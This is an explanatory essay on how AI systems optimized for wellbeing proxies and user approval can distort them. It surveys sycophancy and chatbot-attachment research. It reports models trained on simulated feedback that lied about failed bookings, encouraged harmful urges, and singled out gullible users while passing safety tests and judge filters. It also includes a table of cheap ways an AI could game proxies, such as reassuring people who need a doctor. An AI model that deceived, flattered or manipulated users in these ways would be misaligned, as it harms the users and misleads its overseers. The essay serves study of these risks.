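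Ordinary image classifiers have the weakness Yudkowsky described, on a harmless scale. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that a search for high-scoring images could produce patterns that look like static to people, but which a network labels as a familiar object with near certainty. This is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which optimization goes outside the range where the measure worked.

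A second problem is that people can smile without being happy, so even a flawless smile recognizer wouldn't reliably measure happiness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that has the goal of making people smile and does so by paralyzing their facial muscles into a permanent grin. A recognizer would correctly detect those smiles. Canon's doors also get people to smile whether or not they are happy, though by much milder means.

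Researchers have since used facial expressions to train AI systems. In *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Natasha Jaques and colleagues started with a neural network that draws simple sketches. They showed its sketches to a small group of people, recorded their faces through webcams, and trained a second component to steer the network toward drawings predicted to bring more positive expressions. In separate evaluations, viewers of the new sketches showed significantly more positive expressions and also rated the sketches higher.

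The measure survived in this case, at least in the sense that a second measure rose with it. But the optimization pressure was light, because the system could change only the drawing. It couldn't flatter viewers or ask them to smile, and the easiest way to get a better reaction was to draw something better.

*Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline RL* (Jaques et al., 2020) rewarded a chatbot for several signs of a good conversation, including positive sentiment in the user's messages and typed laughter. The chatbot was trained on recorded conversations and penalized for straying far from the original model's language, which limits how much it can change to increase the reward. When 80 users rated the quality of their conversations, it scored significantly higher than models trained with earlier offline RL methods. The experiment shows that the training method was an improvement, but it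 doesn't show whether anyone felt better afterward.

Typed laughter is also easier to distort than facial expressions. People write "haha" to soften a complaint or to end a conversation politely, and a model that learned to make slightly awkward remarks might get a lot of it.

### Heart rate, cortisol and brain activity

Few people can lower their stress hormones at will, so signals from inside the body are harder to fake than smiles, but they are also harder to interpret. A racing heart can come from joy, fear or climbing stairs. Cortisol, a stress hormone, peaks shortly after waking and rises with hard exercise, so a high reading may reflect the time of day or recent exercise.

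In a review, Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure, alone or in combination, that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Individual brain-imaging studies often find a pattern for each emotion, but the patterns tend to differ between studies. The instruments may be too crude to detect the differences between emotions. The review mainly concerns telling emotions apart, and distinguishing pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones could be easier.

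The circularity that Kaiser and Oswald raised about brain scans applies to every bodily signal. If researchers choose a signal because it matches people's answers about how happy they are, the signal can have the same errors as those answers.

Drugs and electrical stimulation can also change bodily signals directly. Beta-blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the pulse however the patient's life is going, so a system rewarded for a calm heart rate could increase its reward by recommending them. In 1998 the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl whose brain they were mapping before epilepsy surgery. A weak current at one spot on her frontal lobe made her smile, and a stronger one made her laugh. She said she felt amused, and each time she attributed her laughter to whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the people in the room. Her face,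 voice and self-report were all consistent with amusement, so comparing them would not have revealed that an electrode was the cause.

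## What does people's behavior reveal about their wellbeing?

Behavioral proxies for wellbeing are based on actions that take money, time or effort, such as turning down a job or driving across town to see a friend, whereas smiling at a camera or clicking "9" on a rating scale takes almost none. Some proxies record use of a product, such as minutes per day, return visits (retention) and subscriptions. Others record life outside the product, such as sleep, exercise, time with other people, job changes, medical visits and, for whole populations, suicide rates. Companies mostly optimize product use, which tends to bring in revenue.

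### Why economists trust choices

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. An employee can say in a survey that she loves her job and resign the next morning. Turning down a better-paid offer is stronger evidence that she likes her job, because she gives up money to stay. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson built a theory on this idea, now known as revealed preference. According to the theory, someone who picks one option when they could have had another presumably prefers the one they picked. To measure the strength of a preference, researchers can ask people how much money they would need to give something up, and then actually pay some of those who agree to give it up.

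If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, as desire theories hold, people's choices come close to measuring it directly. But a choice only shows which of the available options a person prefers. If a lonely man pays $20 a month for a companion app, we learn that the app is worth at least $20 a month to him, but little about how his life is going. He might pay $50 if he lost his last two friends, so the amount he is willing to pay could rise as his life gets worse.

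### Impulsive and considered preferences

Revealed preference also assumes that people choose what they would want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host would probably have been right to conclude that the guest wanted more.

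Their model applies this to online platforms. A user sees items, such as videos or posts, one at a time. The user's considered self gets an average value $v$ from each item and gives up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability $q$. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing from further items but still gives up $W$ for each one. The user also has an impulsive self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, which the paper calls moreishness. When an item has this appeal, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. The considered self can leave only when an item lacks it.

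The expected session length $T$ and the expected net value to the considered self $S$ are then

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items they watched after they would rather have stopped. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away altogether. Here is an example with $W=1$, $v=1.5$ and $q=0.9$:

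| Moreishness $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length $T$ | Net value $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | – | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, meaning how much its content makes users want more, the setting that maximizes session length always leaves the user with zero value. Sessions get 50% longer as their value to the user falls to zero, and then the user quits.

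If the developer had instead improved the content so that the user stayed interested for 14 items, with no moreishness, the session would still have lasted 14 items, but its value would have been 7 instead of 1. The developer can't distinguish the two cases by session length. A chatbot could likewise lengthen conversations by giving answers that open up a subject, or by ending every answer with a hint of something better to come.

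Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. If the value of an item in the example rises with moreishness, so that $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$, net value rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when sessions last about 18.6 items. Session length then survives only light optimization.

The model assumes, generously, that the company wants to help users and simply misreads the data. It also favors return visits as a measure by assuming that the considered self decides whether to open the app. Real people open apps out of habit, and the model leaves out the cravings that past use can create. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, and a trial discussed in a later section tracked both over weeks of chatbot use. The model also counts only the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. A hedonist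 who thinks the user enjoyed the eleventh video would estimate a smaller loss.

### Paying for a platform not to exist

Experiments in which people give up social media test whether heavy use reflects a benefit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The deactivated group spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their self-reported wellbeing rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Afterward they used Facebook less and wanted less money to give it up again, so their earlier valuations may have overstated what it was worth to them.

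The participants knew they had quit, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Expectation doesn't explain as well why their use stayed lower after the payments ended.

Even a considered decision to keep using a product can be a misleading sign of wellbeing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. TikTok users wanted $59 on average and Instagram users $47. The researchers then offered to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the same university, which they truthfully said they would do if two-thirds of the students there signed up. For this, TikTok users were willing to pay $28 on average and Instagram users $10. By this measure, 64%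 of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would have been better off if the platform didn't exist. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 reports the same reversal from positive to negative value.

Users most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, the value stayed large and positive, which suggests that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at phones. The results could also depend on whether students believed the mass deactivation would happen. On average they gave it about a 45% chance, and those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even more negatively.

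A company looking at retention would miss this, because each student is better off staying while the others stay. AI assistants could create a similar trap if employers came to expect everyone to match the output of people who use them.

Some platforms have tried to move away from engagement, meaning how much people use a product. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* recounts that YouTube pursued a billion hours of viewing a day from 2012 to 2016 but also penalized clickbait, which lowered engagement for a few months until viewers found more satisfying videos. Facebook began ranking posts by how likely they were to lead to "meaningful interactions," which it based on surveys of a panel of users. It estimated that related changes to its video product cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. Facebook published no evaluation of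 how this affected wellbeing. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage, since angry posts attract comments.

### Use and wellbeing among Claude users

Measuring both how much people really use a product and how they feel takes usage logs as well as surveys. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, combined the two. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, and 624 of them responded again in September. People rated their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew their own minds and how connected they were to others.

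How much people used Claude had almost no relationship with any of the four ratings, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the full 47-page report. Use was measured by minutes on the Claude.ai website, active days, number of conversations and time since joining. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users didn't score noticeably lower, though those groups were small. People who used Claude Code, a programming tool, more were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but this may be because people with higher incomes both use it more and are happier.

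Anthropic asked whether people used AI by choice and felt in control of how much they used it. In response, 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit. People who used AI more deliberately gave higher ratings on all four measures, with correlations of .36 for self-knowledge, .29 for relationships, .21 for capability and .17 for life satisfaction.

People who rate everything generously inflate these figures, which are correlations between survey answers, but not the usage figures. When Anthropic adjusted for this habit, the links with self-knowledge and relationships held up fairly well, while those with capability and life satisfaction shrank. The direction of causation is also unclear. Someone who feels cut off from others may open a chatbot by reflex because they have nobody to ask.

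Felt capability was the only one of the four ratings to change significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Changes in Claude use didn't explain the drop. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which may have contributed. The study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so it can't show whether AI played a part.

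The interviews also cast doubt on what this rating measures. Of 535 people interviewed about their skills, 15% said that at least one had deteriorated, yet they didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people may be counting what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, a developer could make users feel more capable while their unaided skills declined, and only a test of those skills, which the study didn't include, would detect the decline.

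The study has other weaknesses. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, notes that only 28% of the first group answered the second survey and that Anthropic wrote its own questions. One outside researcher questioned whether the sample could represent other people, and another noted Anthropic's conflict of interest but found the results plausible. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports that the scales had a Cronbach's alpha of only .60 to .69 and that the logs covered 28 days. But noisy scales can't explain the lack of a link with use, because with a reliability of .65, a true correlation of .30 would still show up as about .24.

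A correlation near zero could still hide real effects. AI use might help some people and harm others, or any use at all might make a difference, which this sample can't show because everyone in it used Claude. Random assignment can find such effects, as in the experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For a developer choosing a measure, however, the result is fairly strong evidence against minutes on Claude, because they don't seem to track wellbeing even before anyone optimizes for them.

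### Phones and language as passive measures

What people do outside the product is harder to record, but phones log location, movement and screen use. Software can use this data to estimate how long someone slept or how often they talked with people nearby. Rui Wang and colleagues (2014) followed 48 Dartmouth College students for a ten-week term and found that those who slept less and had fewer conversations reported more symptoms of depression.

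Such findings often fail to transfer to new people. Sandrine Müller and colleagues (2021) tried to detect depression from GPS data, and measured how often their program ranked a depressed person above someone who wasn't depressed. Guessing would give 50%. The program reached 82% among 57 students, but only 57% when the researchers applied the same procedure to 5,262 people across the United States. Students at one college lead similar lives, so an unusual week stands out, whereas someone in the wider population who rarely leaves home may be depressed, retired or working from home.

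Language has similar problems. Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) used the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients to predict which of them had a diagnosis of depression, and reached 69% on the same scale. Sunny Rai and colleagues (2024) found that such predictions worked much less well for Black Americans than for white Americans, even when the program was trained only on posts by Black Americans. Jessie Sun and colleagues (2020) recorded snippets of people's everyday speech and found that counts of emotion words revealed little about how the speakers said they felt at the time.

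Programs predict wellbeing ratings far better when people describe their wellbeing on request. Oscar Kjell and colleagues (2022) predicted rating-scale answers from such descriptions with a correlation of about .85. But these descriptions are still self-reports, and a chatbot that can influence the ratings can influence the descriptions too. Most passive measures are also trained on questionnaire answers, so they are as circular as the bodily signals.

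### How an AI could raise each proxy

Every proxy in this section has a cheap route to a better number. For job changes, medical visits and suicides, better here means lower.

| Proxy | A cheap way to improve the number |
|---|---|
| Session time | End each reply with a hint of something better to come |
| Return visits | Break off a story at its most exciting point |
| Subscriptions | Store memories that the user would lose by canceling |
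| Sleep | Encourage the user to lie still in bed, which many trackers count as sleep |
| Exercise | Recommend whatever the tracker counts most generously |
| Time with others | Book crowded events where the user hardly talks to anyone |
| Job changes | Talk unhappy employees into staying |
| Medical visits | Reassure people who ought to see a doctor |
| Suicide rate | Close the accounts of people at risk, so that their deaths no longer count |
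| Phone-sensing score | Send the user on errands around town |
| Language score | Suggest cheerful wording for the user's messages |

The routes near the top mostly require the AI to change its own replies, which it can easily do millions of times a day. To change someone's evenings, it has to persuade them to go out, and other people have to cooperate. Feedback is also slower, because a developer may wait months to learn whether a user changed jobs. In the toy model from the first section, these obstacles mean a lower $k$, so less of the system's effort goes into distortion.

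Offline behavior is also hard to interpret. Fewer resignations could mean that jobs have improved or that employees have given up hope of finding better ones, and more medical visits could mean that people are sicker or that they are finally getting help. In the Facebook experiment, a measure of time spent offline would have counted an evening alone with the television the same as an evening with friends. Even suicide is an unreliable guide to average wellbeing. Mary Daly and colleagues (2011) found that US states with higher life satisfaction tend to have higher suicide rates, perhaps because unhappy people feel worse among happy ones. Suicide is also rare. At the US rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, there would be about 140 deaths a year among an app's million typical users, give or take 12 by chance, so a developer could easily miss a 10% change.

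An AI that people trust can influence what they do offline, especially if it manages their calendar or advises them on their health and work. Even a slight influence could distort a measure based on medical visits. If the AI talked one in fifty worried users out of seeing a doctor, the effect would be hard to spot in any single conversation. But among ten million such users, 200,000 fewer would see a doctor, and the drop in visits would look like an improvement in health.

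## What does an AI learn when it is trained on users' approval?

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up ratings for free, and each one takes the user a single click. Each rating is a self-report about one reply, not about the user's life. People can like a reply that does them no good, much as students at the Air Force Academy tended to like calculus professors who left them less prepared for later courses. Training on these ratings puts optimization pressure on approval, and the effect on wellbeing depends on how closely approval and wellbeing are connected.

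### From a click to a training signal

Developers have traditionally paid people to compare two replies to the same prompt. They train a preference model to predict which reply people would choose, and then use its predictions as the chatbot's reward. Thumbs ratings don't fit this method, because a user normally sees and rates only one reply. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a training method that can use unpaired ratings, and a company could apply it like this:

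1. Release the model and record the conversations that users rate.
2. Sort the rated replies into liked and disliked.
3. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce replies like the liked ones in similar contexts, and less likely to produce replies like the disliked ones.
4. Release the adjusted model and start again.

A thumbs-up doesn't record why the user gave it. Users approve of useful help, but also of anything else that makes them feel good about the reply at that moment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why people might approve of replies that harm them: they like to hear their opinions confirmed, the harm may come after they have rated the reply, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. If an assistant fails to book a flight but tells the customer that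 it succeeded, the customer will probably be as pleased as if it had. When the booking system is down, making the customer believe the flight is booked may be the only way to get a thumbs-up.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues ran this loop using other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta whose safety training initially prevented almost all harmful replies.

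| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or violence, and likes encouragement | Encourage the urge, sometimes with advice on how to act on it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will enjoy it if they do | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
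| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when trained this way.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy talk because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. So the researchers made only some users "gameable," meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and gave the model a short background on each user. The gameable users came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the background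 didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

Some invented approval rates show why such a small minority can be enough:

| What the model does | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone's urges | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

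Encouraging everyone would ruin the ratings, but a model that can tell the groups apart can treat them differently without losing approval. The company would see approval rise by 1.4 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement. Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity might not reveal the problem either, since the trained model in the 2% experiment scored about the same on them as the original.

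### Why safety data and AI judges sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the published tests, so a developer would have trusted the model more, though it was about as harmful as before. General safety examples probably teach a model little about the particular users whose approval depends on harmful replies.

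The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. However, the filter left in manipulation that the judge didn't detect, so the model learned to steer customers away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the remaining borderline ones were enough to teach the model harmful behavior.

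When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice. Either way, developers shouldn't treat a model's stated concern for users as evidence that users benefit.

The main limit of these experiments is that all the users were simulated. They approved of harmful replies because the researchers had designed them to, so we can't infer how many real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of such users, and that repeatedly releasing these models to real people would be costly and possibly unethical. They also cite work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Evaluators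 should be harder to manipulate than users, because a model usually has no information about the evaluator. These arguments are a good defense of the claim that the mechanism exists, but they don't establish how often real users' clicks would teach a model to encourage someone's drinking rather than something milder, such as flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT more sycophantic, involved real users. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said it believed that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

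OpenAI's A/B test compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so good ratings in the test partly just confirmed that the training had worked. A held-out measure, which developers use only to check the result and not for training or tuning, would have been more informative. But OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and the expert testers who had doubts were mostly worried about tone and style.

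OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned to let volunteers try some models early, but none of these changes removes users' ratings from training.

Removing users' approval from training might not eliminate sycophancy, because models can become sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate sample answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage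 points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose more in the last stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%, although that stage rewards answers that a program can check. These models learned from fixed public datasets, so the results may not apply to a company that trains repeatedly on its own users' clicks.

### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophancy affects people who ask for advice. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one example, which The Decoder describes, someone had left their trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. In the top reply, a person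 explained that visitors to such parks should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with people whose chatbot disapproved of what they had done, those with a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. The effects on judgment were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined a conflict. In participants' letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

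Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral comparison group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore support the claim that a sycophantic adviser is worse than a critical one more strongly than the claim that it is worse than no adviser.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who received no AI advice. Their 1,500 participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but its advice still brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had no significant effect on this gap compared with no advice. Apparently people learned something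 useful from the ordinary chatbot despite its bias, and extra sycophancy canceled the benefit. These were mostly decisions about money and policy, so the result may not apply to a quarrel with a friend.

The participants found the more sycophantic version very slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found little demand for extra flattery. They randomly assigned about 400 people to different versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which the participants used to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. On a separate test in which a user kept pushing for wrong answers, a version instructed to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and a strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying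 than the others, and didn't rate the sycophantic version significantly differently from the ordinary one.

These results make sense if people dislike contradiction but gain little from more flattery than chatbots already provide. Training on approval would then push a frank model toward the current level of sycophancy, but not much further for the average user. It could still go further with particular users, as it did in the 2% experiment.

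### Ratings of disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential," meaning whether a conversation could leave a user with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Severe examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that government agents are following them, and users sending Claude's messages to a partner word for word. According to Anthropic, severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate or severe cases of any type were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

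To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that the user had actually acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own, but it stayed above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

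The drop is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice rarely praise it. The result for false beliefs is more worrying, because users who don't know a belief is false have no reason to complain about it. But people choose whether to leave a rating, and we don't know how the same users would have rated better replies.

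Sharma and colleagues also tested whether selecting for approval makes disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those that a preference model scored highest. Anthropic had trained this model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting by its scores neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much, though the raw thumbs ratings would suggest an increase.

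### Which of these findings concern wellbeing?

Thumbs ratings, quality ratings, trust and intention to return all measure approval. None of these studies measured life satisfaction or momentary affect. The simulations involved no real people whose wellbeing could change, and OpenAI published no data on how the GPT-4o update affected its users' lives.

Willingness to repair a conflict is closer to wellbeing. On an objective list that includes friendship, an unresolved quarrel is usually a loss, and most people presumably want their friendships to last. But the experiments mainly measured intentions, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. Many desire theorists and objective list theorists would also care whether people have accurate beliefs and live by their own values, but the disempowerment analysis mostly measured the potential for harm. There is therefore strong evidence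 that people can approve of worse advice, but only indirect evidence that their lives go worse. Trials that followed users for several weeks (covered in the next section) test this more directly. An AI that changed what people value would raise a further problem, discussed in a later section.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated opinions about AI language research 71.7% of the time.

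Anthropic's own figures suggest that its models are becoming less sycophantic. It found sycophancy in 9% of the personal guidance conversations with Claude that it studied from March and April 2026. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). After using guidance data to train Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as with Opus 4.6. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's findings, because they counted arguments, while Anthropic's classifier checked for behavior such as being willing to push back and giving only deserved praise.

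Claude Sonnet 5 is also markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic reports that it gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Optimization can distort a sycophancy score too, since a model can lower its score by disagreeing with people who are right.

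## Which measures moved apart when people used AI for weeks?

Researchers have begun to follow people for weeks and measure several things at once, because a thumbs-up can't show whether someone will tire of the chatbot, grow attached to it or see less of their friends over the following month. In most of these trials, engagement, mood and mental health did not all rise together, so a developer can't assume that optimizing whichever is easiest to collect will improve the others.

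### Setting a chatbot's warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials with 3,534 British adults. The trials tested the effects of "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, simulate emotion, claim to have lived experiences and signal that they are invested in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

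The researchers needed to control how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, and they did this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model toward a trait:

$$a' = a + \lambda v.$$

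Here $a$ is the original activations, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. To find $v$, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the other replies more likely. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five doses from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to 1 (the most relationship-seeking).

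The researchers steered the model instead of prompting it to be warm or cold because users can override a prompt during a conversation. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly with steering strength.

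The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth, though. The model's score on a sycophancy benchmark rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so the trials tested friendliness and flattery together.

### What rose with warmth and what didn't

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and gave half the chatbots a memory of past conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking doses with the relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. The first seven rows use scales of 0 to 100.

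| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 |
| Likeability | +5.4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

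In the first session, people found relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for relationship-seeking AI and rose by 0.19 for relationship-avoiding AI, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding relationship-avoiding AI more engaging. A company that tested both kinds of chatbot for a day would therefore overestimate how much its users would prefer the relationship-seeking one a month later. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable throughout.

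Engagingness and attachment both peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found strong displays of emotion from a machine off-putting. The intention to seek AI companionship also peaked at 0.5. To see where commercial models stood, Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28.

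Nobody trained these chatbots on the participants' answers, but a developer choosing a version by engagingness would have picked 0.5, and so would one choosing by attachment. The two might have found their agreement reassuring, even though the results for emotional and social health would have given neither of them a reason to pick it.

### Liking and wanting

Liking and wanting usually go together, but addiction researchers have found that people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the ratings of engagingness and likeability. They measured wanting with what they call separation distress, asking people every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

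Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, while people felt less understood by the AI each week. Both changes were faster with relationship-seeking AI. In a friendship, excitement may fade as attachment grows, but people normally feel more understood too.

Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. Some of the rise may come from people answering, in effect, a different question, because "finished this week" meant finished for good that Friday. The evidence that relationship-seeking AI produced more separation distress on average is stronger, because everyone was about to lose access, whichever AI they used.

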